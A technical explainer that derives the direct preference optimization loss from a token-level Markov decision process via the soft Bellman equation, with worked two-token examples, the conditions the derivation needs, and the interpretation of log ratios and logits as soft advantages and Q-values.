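# Direct Preference Optimization as Token-Level Q-Function Learning

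## Background: preference tuning and text as a sequence of token decisions

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. It uses a single logistic loss on pairs of responses and needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a derivation that treats a whole response as one choice. Language models, however, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived the same loss from a token-by-token decision process. They interpret the next-token probabilities of a DPO-trained model as encoding a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total future reward that follows from an action.

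### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data are triples: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "loss"). An annotator has seen both responses to the same prompt and picked one. RLHF assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the picks are noisy readings of it. The usual model of the noise comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

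$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the pick a coin flip. A gap of 1 makes the better response win 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 makes it win 95% of the time.

The preference probability depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses, so adding to $r$ any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. No amount of preference data can therefore determine the absolute level of the reward, and DPO works because of this invariance.

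Classical RLHF first fits a reward model to the pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. It then trains the language model, called the policy and written $\pi$, to score well on that reward.

### The KL-penalised objective

A policy that chases a learned reward without restraint tends to drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. In the form that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give for the whole family of methods, the objective is

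$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence relative to the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

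Optimising this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this task, takes a lot of memory and computation. According to Wang and colleagues, PPO keeps four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward model and value model) and samples fresh responses at every gradient step.

### The 2023 derivation, with a response as one action

The objective has an exact solution, which DPO takes as its starting point. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof. Define

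$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Expanding $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$ at all,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not involve $\pi$, and the second is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, the best attainable score is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and any other policy falls short by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

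In practice the formula looks useless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The DPO derivation gets rid of it in a few lines:

1. Take logarithms of the optimal policy and solve for the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\dfrac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
2. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which contains only $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$.
3. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels.
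4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximise the likelihood of the recorded preferences.

The result is the DPO loss. If $\ell_\theta(y)$ stands for the scaled log ratio $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ of a response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

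This is the reward-model loss with $\ell_\theta(y)$ in place of the reward. This quantity is called the implicit reward, and the 2023 paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it. Training needs the policy, the reference model and a fixed dataset of preference pairs.

### Text generation as a token-level MDP

Reinforcement learning describes step-by-step choice with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which action, and a reward for each step. Text fits this framework almost directly, as Han and Hu (2026) set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* as follows.

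- The state $s_t$ is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. The initial state $s_0$ is the prompt alone.
- The action $a_t$ is the next token, from the model's vocabulary.
- The next state is the concatenation of the two, $s_{t+1}=s_ta_t$. There is no chance in this step: given the prefix and the token, the new prefix is certain.
- A special end-of-sequence token finishes the response. It leads to an absorbing state, from which no further reward comes.

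Many reinforcement-learning problems discount a reward $t$ steps ahead by a factor $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma<1$. The token-level MDP does not discount rewards, so a reward at token 500 counts as much as one at token 5. The sums of rewards are then finite only if generation eventually stops, which a cap on response length guarantees.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives all of $r(x,y)$. The formalism also allows a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ at every token. Rafailov and colleagues use this more general form in the Bradley-Terry model, so the probability of a preference depends on the difference between the two responses' summed token rewards.

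A model's probability for a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the response's implicit reward is a sum of scaled log ratios, one per token, each equal to $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)]$ for its token $a$ and prefix $s$. This identity holds for any two language models, but it does not yet give the individual terms a meaning.

### Values, and the mismatch between PPO and DPO

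Reinforcement learning has three standard quantities for judging a step before the outcome is known. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed to $a$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average at $s$. Because the current prefix and token determine the next prefix, $Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^\pi(sa)$, which is the token's immediate reward plus the value of the prefix it produces. The same relation holds for the best possible policy, for which the value of a prefix is the maximum of $Q$ over tokens. Equations that relate the value of one state to the value of the next are called Bellman equations.

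Suppose a response starts with token A or B. If it starts with A, the next token is C or D, and the response AC gets a reward of 2 while AD gets 0. A response that starts with B always gets 1. The reference policy chooses between the two options with equal probability each time, so its expected reward is 1 after either A or B, and both tokens have zero advantage. The best policy always follows A with C, so its expected reward after A is 2.

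PPO-style RLHF uses quantities like these at every token. Its value model estimates the value of each prefix, and these estimates determine how strongly to reinforce each token, even though the reward model scores only complete responses. The 2023 derivation of DPO instead treats the prompt as the only state and the entire response as a single action. In this set-up, known as a contextual bandit, the Q-function is simply the reward $r(x,y)$. The two methods solve the same penalised problem, but only PPO-style RLHF came with an account of what happens at each token. Rafailov and colleagues start from this mismatch.

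The contrast applies to PPO in particular, because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later and widely used algorithm, also has no value model. Han and Hu explain that a value function over prefixes is difficult to learn, and that the reward of the whole response can be used in place of each token's advantage. The complaint about preference methods is still current. *TokenRatio* (2026) objects that in most preference objectives token-wise optimality "is not explicitly enforced but remains implicit", and proposes modelling preferences at the token level instead.

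### Soft values

The ordinary definitions leave out the KL penalty, and with the penalty included the best policy no longer puts everything on the top-scoring token. The versions that include it go by the name "soft". For the optimal policy they are

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(sa),$$

with $V=0$ once the response has ended. The soft advantage is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and the optimal policy is

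$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Throughout, $V$, $Q$ and $A$ without a superscript mean these soft, optimal quantities. $V(s)$ is the best attainable reward minus KL penalty from prefix $s$ onward. $Q(s,a)$ includes the KL penalties for all later tokens but not the one for the current token. Schulman and colleagues define it this way because the current penalty does not depend on which token is sampled.

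The log-sum-exp replaces the maximum because the policy now picks a whole distribution over tokens at each prefix, maximising expected $Q$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The identity behind the 2023 derivation shows that the highest attainable value of this objective is the log-sum-exp. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q*, trace this result to the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a standard result in convex duality, and show that the log-sum-exp approaches the hard maximum as $\beta$ goes to 0. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) adds that, for language models, this maximum covers only the tokens to which the reference gives positive probability, so all other tokens are excluded whatever their reward.

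In the example, with $\beta=1$, the soft value of the prefix A is $\log(\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12e^0)\approx1.43$, between the reference policy's average of 1 and the maximum of 2. It is about 1.93 with $\beta=0.1$ and 1.05 with $\beta=10$. At $\beta=1$, the soft value of the prompt is about 1.24, so the soft advantages of A and B are about 0.19 and −0.24. The optimal policy therefore starts with A about 61% of the time.

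The policy solves the penalised problem only if the soft Q-function goes into the exponential. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that the ordinary optimal Q-function omits future KL costs, and that the reference policy's Q-function gives a third update. In the example, the ordinary optimal Q-function would make the response start with A 73% of the time, and the reference policy's Q-function 50%. The soft Q-function agrees with the whole-response formula, since $\log Z(x)$ is also 1.24 and both give the response AC a probability of 0.53. This agreement depends on each token choice fully determining the next prefix.

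### Where the reference policy sits

In the definitions above, the reference policy appears inside $V$. Liu (2026) gives the same equations for general MDPs, with discounting and random transitions, in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives them for language models, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into a bonus for the policy's entropy (its randomness) and a term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, which they count as part of the reward. Their Q-function, written $\tilde Q$ here to avoid confusing the two, therefore includes the reference-policy term.

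| | Reference policy in $V$ | Reference policy in $Q$, as in Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(sa)$ | $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ |
| Value | $V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$ | $V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{\tilde Q(s,a)/\beta}$, the same number |
| Q-function minus value | $\beta\log[\pi^*(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)]$ | $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$ |

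Leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ out of the sum makes the optimal policy an ordinary softmax of $\tilde Q/\beta$, the same form in which a language model turns its raw output scores, the logits, into probabilities. The last row shows the drawback. The paper defines the advantage as the Q-function minus the value and also identifies it with the log ratio of policy to reference. These two quantities are equal when $V$ includes the reference policy, but they differ with $\tilde Q$.

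The 2024 paper's recap of the original DPO derivation also mistakenly leaves $\beta$ out of the exponent in $\pi^*$ and writes $-Z(x)$ instead of $+\beta\log Z(x)$. The loss is still correct because the $Z(x)$ term cancels.

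## Deriving the DPO loss from the soft Bellman equation

When a whole response counts as one action, the Q-function equals the reward, so solving the optimal-policy formula for $Q$ gives the reward. At the token level, $Q(s,a)$ also includes everything that happens after token $a$, so the same formula doesn't isolate that token's reward. Rafailov and colleagues recover it with the soft Bellman equation, which relates each Q-value to the value of the next prefix. Their derivation takes six steps. The version below keeps the reference policy in $V$, as does *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which uses the result to train a small model with a larger one as its teacher.

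### The optimal policy at one prefix

Fix a prefix $s$ and treat the soft values of all longer prefixes as known. Then $Q(s,\cdot)$ is a list of fixed numbers, one per token, and the problem is to choose next-token probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

Gao and colleagues solve it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ to zero gives

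$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-(\beta+\lambda).$$

The quantity in brackets is the same for every token, and the probabilities sum to 1 only if it equals the log-sum-exp $V(s)$. The objective is strictly concave, so this solution is the unique maximum:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.\tag{1}$$

The calculation can treat later values as known without circularity because response length is capped. It can start from complete responses, whose value is zero, and work back to the prompt one token at a time.

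This first step assumes that the policy is free to take any distribution at every prefix and that it is exactly optimal. The reference must also give every token a positive probability, since otherwise the log ratio has a zero in its denominator.

The derivation also assumes, less obviously, that all possible next tokens at a prefix share one $\beta$. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) restates the derivation and extends it to a penalty strength $\beta_t$ that varies along the response, which it uses to weight sentences by quality scores. The derivation still holds if $\beta_t$ depends only on the prefix. But *2D-DPO* also lets $\beta_t$ depend on the token, which changes the Lagrange condition to $\beta_a\log[\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)]=Q(s,a)-\beta_a-\lambda$. The amount subtracted from $Q$ now differs between tokens, so the weighted log ratio is no longer an advantage.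 Because a sentence's quality score depends on the tokens in the sentence, the proof does not cover the weights that the method uses.

### From Q-values to rewards

The second step is the soft Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(sa),\tag{2}$$

with $V(sa)=0$ if $a$ completes the response. It assumes that rewards carry no discount and that the token fully determines the next prefix. With random transitions, an average over possible next states would replace $V(sa)$.

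Taking logarithms in (1) and substituting (2) for $Q$ gives the third step, an identity for a single token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s,a)+V(sa)-V(s).\tag{3}$$

This requires no new assumption. The left side contains only the next-token probabilities of two language models. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. A token with no reward of its own can therefore have a large log ratio, positive if it leads to a prefix with better prospects and negative if it rules out a good continuation. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that equations of this kind, which link values to log-probabilities along one sequence, are called path consistency equations.

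### The telescoping sum

Write a response as tokens $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$, with $s_0=x$ and $s_{t+1}=s_ta_t$. The fourth step adds up (3) over the whole response. The value terms on the right are

$$\big[V(s_1)-V(s_0)\big]+\big[V(s_2)-V(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[V(s_T)-V(s_{T-1})\big].$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $V(s_T)-V(s_0)$ remains. The response is complete, so $V(s_T)=0$, and

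$$\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)-V(x).\tag{4}$$

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same result with slightly different algebra because their Q-function contains the reference term. They set the first token apart, convert the rest to log ratios, and then add and subtract $V(s_0)$ to convert the first token as well.

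Equation (4) holds for each response separately, as *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) emphasises. An identity that held only on average over the policy's own responses would be of little use here, because a preference dataset contains specific responses, many of which the optimal policy would rarely generate.

The constant $V(x)$ is the normaliser of the 2023 derivation under another name. Dividing the soft value by $\beta$ and exponentiating turns its definition into

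$$e^{V(s)/\beta}=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}.$$

If we substitute the same formula for $e^{V(sa)/\beta}$ and repeat until every branch ends, the reference probabilities multiply and the rewards add along each branch. At the prompt, this gives $e^{V(x)/\beta}=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R(y)$ is the total reward of response $y$. That sum is $Z(x)$, so $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), which uses these soft values to guide a tree search during generation, states the same equality. Equation (4) is therefore the 2023 formula for the reward, with the log ratio and the reward each split into per-token terms.

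### From rewards to the loss

The fifth step brings in the annotators. The Bradley-Terry model over summed token rewards makes the probability of preferring $y_w$ equal to $\sigma(R(y_w)-R(y_l))$. By (4), each total reward is a sum of log ratios plus $V(x)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\Big).\tag{5}$$

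The lengths $N$ and $M$ can differ because each sum telescopes separately. The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* handles these with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has probability $e^{R(y)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{R(y')}$ over the remaining responses $y'$, so the common factor $e^{V(x)}$ cancels.

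In the sixth step, the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, replaces the unknown $\pi^*$, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\Big)\Big].\tag{6}$$

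Rafailov and colleagues describe this step as minimising the KL divergence from the preferences in the dataset to those the policy implies. This description is equivalent because the two objectives differ only by a term that does not involve $\theta$. Their printed loss has $\pi^*$ inside the logarithms, and the appendix of *2D-DPO* repeats this error. It must be $\pi_\theta$, as in Gao and colleagues' version, because otherwise the loss would not depend on the parameters being trained.

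The sum of a response's next-token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the response, so (6) is the original DPO loss. It has the same value on every pair for every setting of the parameters, and therefore the same gradient. Someone who already trains with DPO has no code to change. In the notation of (6), the gradient from *Direct Preference Optimization* for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\Big],$$

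where $m$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, and it shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly by a wider margin. It is a single number for the pair. Every token of the chosen response gets the same upward weight and every token of the rejected response the same downward weight, whatever their advantages.

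So the 2024 derivation changes only how to interpret the loss. In the 2023 derivation, the total log ratio of a response represents its reward, up to a constant that depends on the prompt, and the individual terms have no separate meaning. In the 2024 derivation, each term is the soft advantage of one token at the optimum. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) accepts this in theory but objects that $\pi^*$ is hard to reach in practice, because the training signal is one label for each pair of complete responses. The uniform weights in the gradient support the objection, since they mean a single pair can't distinguish between tokens. Any differences have to emerge from many pairs in which the same token appears alongside better and worse tokens.

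### A worked example with two tokens

We can adapt the earlier example to a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. Every response is two tokens long, so no end-of-sequence token is needed. The rewards, given at the last token, are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for both BA and BB. The reference policy is again uniform, and $\beta=1$.

As before, $V(\text{A})\approx1.434$. Both responses that start with B have a reward of 1, so $V(\text{B})=1$, and

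$$V(\text{prompt})=\log\big(\tfrac12e^{1.434}+\tfrac12e^{1}\big)\approx1.240.$$

Equation (3) then gives every log ratio. The first token has zero reward, so its log ratio is the change in value, which is $1.434-1.240\approx0.194$ for A and $1-1.240=-0.240$ for B. The second token ends the response, so its log ratio is its reward minus the value of the prefix before it. After A, that is $2-1.434=0.566$ for A and $0-1.434=-1.434$ for B. After B, it is $1-1=0$ for either token.

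| Response | Reward | First log ratio | Second log ratio | Total | Reward minus 1.240 | Probability under $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
| AB | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | −1.240 | 0.072 |
| BA | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 | 0.197 |
| BB | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 | 0.197 |

The totals match the rewards minus 1.240 in every row, as (4) requires. The first A has a positive log ratio even in AB, the worst response, because its log ratio reflects the value of the possible continuations of A before the second token is chosen. The whole penalty for choosing B therefore appears in the second token's log ratio.

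The preferences are also correct. AA scores $0.760-(-0.240)=1.000$ higher than BA, which matches the difference between their rewards and gives a 73% preference for AA under the Bradley-Terry model. AA and AB share a first token, so its contribution of 0.194 cancels. The full difference of 2 comes from the second tokens and gives an 88% preference for AA.

Applying the whole-response formula to the last column gives the same numbers. The reference gives each response a probability of 0.25, so the implicit reward is $\log(0.534/0.25)\approx0.760$ for AA and $\log(0.197/0.25)\approx-0.240$ for BA. For a pair with AA chosen and BA rejected, the loss at the optimum is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx0.313$ with either method. When the policy equals the reference, the loss is $\log2\approx0.693$.

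### The same identity from the whole-response solution

Zhang reaches the token-level identity from the other end, with the policy that generated the training samples in the role of the reference. The starting point is the optimal distribution over complete responses, in which each response has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Adding up the responses that begin with prefix $s$ gives that prefix a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference's ways of finishing it. Dividing the probability of $sa$ by the probability of $s$ gives the next-token probability:

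$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid sa]}{\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]}.$$

With $F(s)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$, the log ratio is $F(sa)-F(s)$. Since $F(s)$ is the reward already earned plus $V(s)$, this is equation (3) again. In the example, the average of $e^{R}$ is 4.195 after A and 3.456 at the prompt, a ratio of 1.214. Multiplying this by the reference policy's 50% chance of starting with A gives the optimal policy's 61% chance.

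This route doesn't use the Bellman equation, and it makes the agreement between the two derivations less surprising. Any distribution over complete responses determines the next-token probabilities at every prefix with nonzero probability. The 2023 solution therefore already contained the token-level advantages, and the soft Bellman equation provides their interpretation.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), a comparison of RLHF and DPO, writes the optimum as a running total that starts at $\beta\log Z$ and adds each token's log ratio. When the reward comes only at the end, the total after each token equals the soft value of the current prefix, and the total after the last token equals the reward. The totals are 1.240, 1.434, 2 for AA; 1.240, 1.434, 0 for AB; and 1.240, 1, 1 for BA.

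### The conditions

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls the telescoping result "standard" and states conditions for it, including deterministic transitions, a finite $Z$ and a finite expected absolute reward under the optimal policy. A length cap leaves only finitely many responses, so if token rewards are also finite, both finiteness conditions hold. Besides deterministic transitions and no discounting, the full derivation of the DPO loss relies on six conditions.

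- Both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose a second prompt gives every response a reward of 3. Its soft value is 3 and all its log ratios are zero, so a comparison of totals would put AA, with a reward of 2 and a total of 0.760, above a response with a reward of 3. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* considers rewards that depend on some further context as well as the response. There the compared responses must share that context too, or at least have the same normaliser.

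- The responses are complete. Summing (3) over only the first $k$ tokens leaves the reward so far plus $V(s_k)-V(x)$. In the example, the one-token prefixes A and B have both earned nothing, so a Bradley-Terry annotator who looked only at earned reward would choose between them by coin flip. Their log ratios differ by 0.434, which implies a 61% preference for A. For ordinary text, the sum must also include the log ratio of the end-of-sequence token. Without it, the value of the text that might still have followed stays in the total.

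- The value after the end is zero. This follows from the definition of the absorbing state. The cancellation in (5) would survive any constant, as long as it was the same for both responses. A response that hits a length limit in mid-sentence counts as finished only if the decision process ends at that limit too.

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model over summed reward. If annotators responded to the average reward per token instead, both sides of (4) would need dividing by the length, and the prompt's value would no longer cancel. With $V(x)=1.240$, a two-token response would carry an offset of 0.62 and a four-token response an offset of 0.31.

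- The reference policy has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* assumes this in its proofs. If the reference in the example never wrote A after A, the optimal policy could not write AA either. The log ratio would be the logarithm of zero over zero, and a preference pair with AA in it would have no defined loss. Xie and colleagues set the loss to infinity for any policy that gives probability to a response the reference excludes. A softmax over finite logits meets the condition automatically.

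- The policy is exactly optimal for the reward behind the preferences.

The derivation works for any reference policy with full support, but full support guarantees little about learning. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two actions and a reference policy that rarely takes the better one. They use it to analyse online DPO, which collects new preference labels on the model's own responses in each round. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best attainable objective value for up to $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$.

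The same paper gives an exact expression for what happens when optimality fails. Take any function $f(s,a)$, whether or not it is the true soft Q-function, and let $V_f$ and $\pi_f$ be the soft value and the policy that follow from using it in place of $Q$. Then for every complete response

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(y)-V_f(x)+\sum_{t}\big[f(s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)-V_f(s_{t+1})\big].$$

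The terms in the last sum are Bellman errors. They are zero when $f$ is the optimal soft Q-function, and the equation then reduces to (4). An untrained policy corresponds to $f=0$, so each Bellman error is the negative of the token's reward. Together the errors cancel $R(y)$ and leave a log ratio of zero, as expected when the policy equals its reference.

A trained policy can fit its data perfectly and still have Bellman errors. Suppose the preference data for the example contain only the pairs AA against AB and BA against BB, with unlimited labels, and the model has separate parameters for each prefix. The two responses in each pair share their first token, so the gradient for that token cancels and the model's probability of starting with A stays at one half. The second-token log ratios converge to their correct values, 0.566 and −1.434 after A and zero after B. The total log ratios for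 AA and BA are then 0.566 and 0, which implies a 64% preference for AA over BA, when the true figure is 73%. The margin is too small by 0.434, which is the difference between the Bellman errors of the two possible first tokens. Adding pairs that compare a response starting with A to one starting with B would remove this shortfall.

Gao and colleagues rely on exact optimality when they turn the derivation into a training signal. They show that the DPO objective and the token-level objective have the same optimal policy, then substitute a DPO-trained model for $\pi^*$ in (3) and call the resulting log ratio the advantage function. The derivation justifies that name for the optimal policy, but whether it fits the trained model depends on how small training has made the Bellman errors.

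## What the per-token log ratio and the logits stand for

Equation (3) relates a reward for each token, a soft Q-function and a policy. A trained language model provides only its logits and the policy computed from them. Rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one-to-one, but many Q-functions produce the same policy, so the policy does not fully determine the reward.

### Rewards and Q-functions

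Rafailov and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that, for a given reference policy and $\beta$, rewards and optimal soft Q-functions in the token-level MDP correspond one to one. The proof works backward from complete responses.

Suppose two different rewards $r$ and $r'$ had the same optimal Q-function. They must differ at some prefix $s$ and token $a$. Responses are finite, so we can pick a pair $(s,a)$ late enough that the two rewards agree on everything that can follow it. Soft values depend only on rewards still to come, so $V_r(sa)=V_{r'}(sa)$. The Bellman equation (2) then gives

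$$Q_r(s,a)-Q_{r'}(s,a)=r(s,a)-r'(s,a)\neq0,$$

which contradicts the assumption. For the other direction, take any function $Q$, compute $V$ from it with the log-sum-exp, and set $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(sa)$. That reward has $Q$ as its optimal soft Q-function.

The proof works backward from the last token and requires that no prefix recur. In a general MDP, an agent can return to a state, so the state's value can depend on itself. Earlier work on the same correspondence used a discount factor below 1, which RLHF usually omits. The discount is unnecessary here because each token lengthens the prefix, so no state repeats.

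### The free shift in the logits

Rafailov and colleagues treat the policy as a softmax of the logits divided by $\beta$, so the logits serve as $\tilde Q$, the Q-function that includes the reference term. For a model that samples at the usual temperature of 1, $\beta$ times the logits serve as $\tilde Q$ instead. Adding a constant $c(s)$ to every logit at prefix $s$ multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which leaves every probability unchanged.

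The DPO loss depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so training does not directly constrain the constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same invariance for reward learning in general and notes that it makes the objective flat in those directions.

A model's logits equal Q-values only up to an unknown constant for each prefix. The difference between two tokens' values at the same prefix is meaningful, because $\tilde Q(s,a)-\tilde Q(s,b)=\beta\log[\pi^*(a\mid s)/\pi^*(b\mid s)]$, but values at different prefixes can't be compared. For example, a largest logit of 14 at one position and 9 at another doesn't mean that the response had better prospects at the first position.

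*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using deviations from the mean. It proves that an optimal policy's logits and Q-values deviate by the same amount from their respective means under the policy, so either can be used to compute an advantage. The log ratio also avoids the problem because it contains only normalised probabilities.

### From a policy to its rewards

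By Lemma 1, each shifted Q-function belongs to a different reward. If we subtract $\Phi(s)$ from every Q-value at prefix $s$, the soft value there also falls by $\Phi(s)$, and the Bellman equation gives the new reward as

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(sa)-\Phi(s).\tag{7}$$

This is potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to add helpful intermediate rewards. They proved that adding a difference of potentials always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other added reward can make the learned policy suboptimal.

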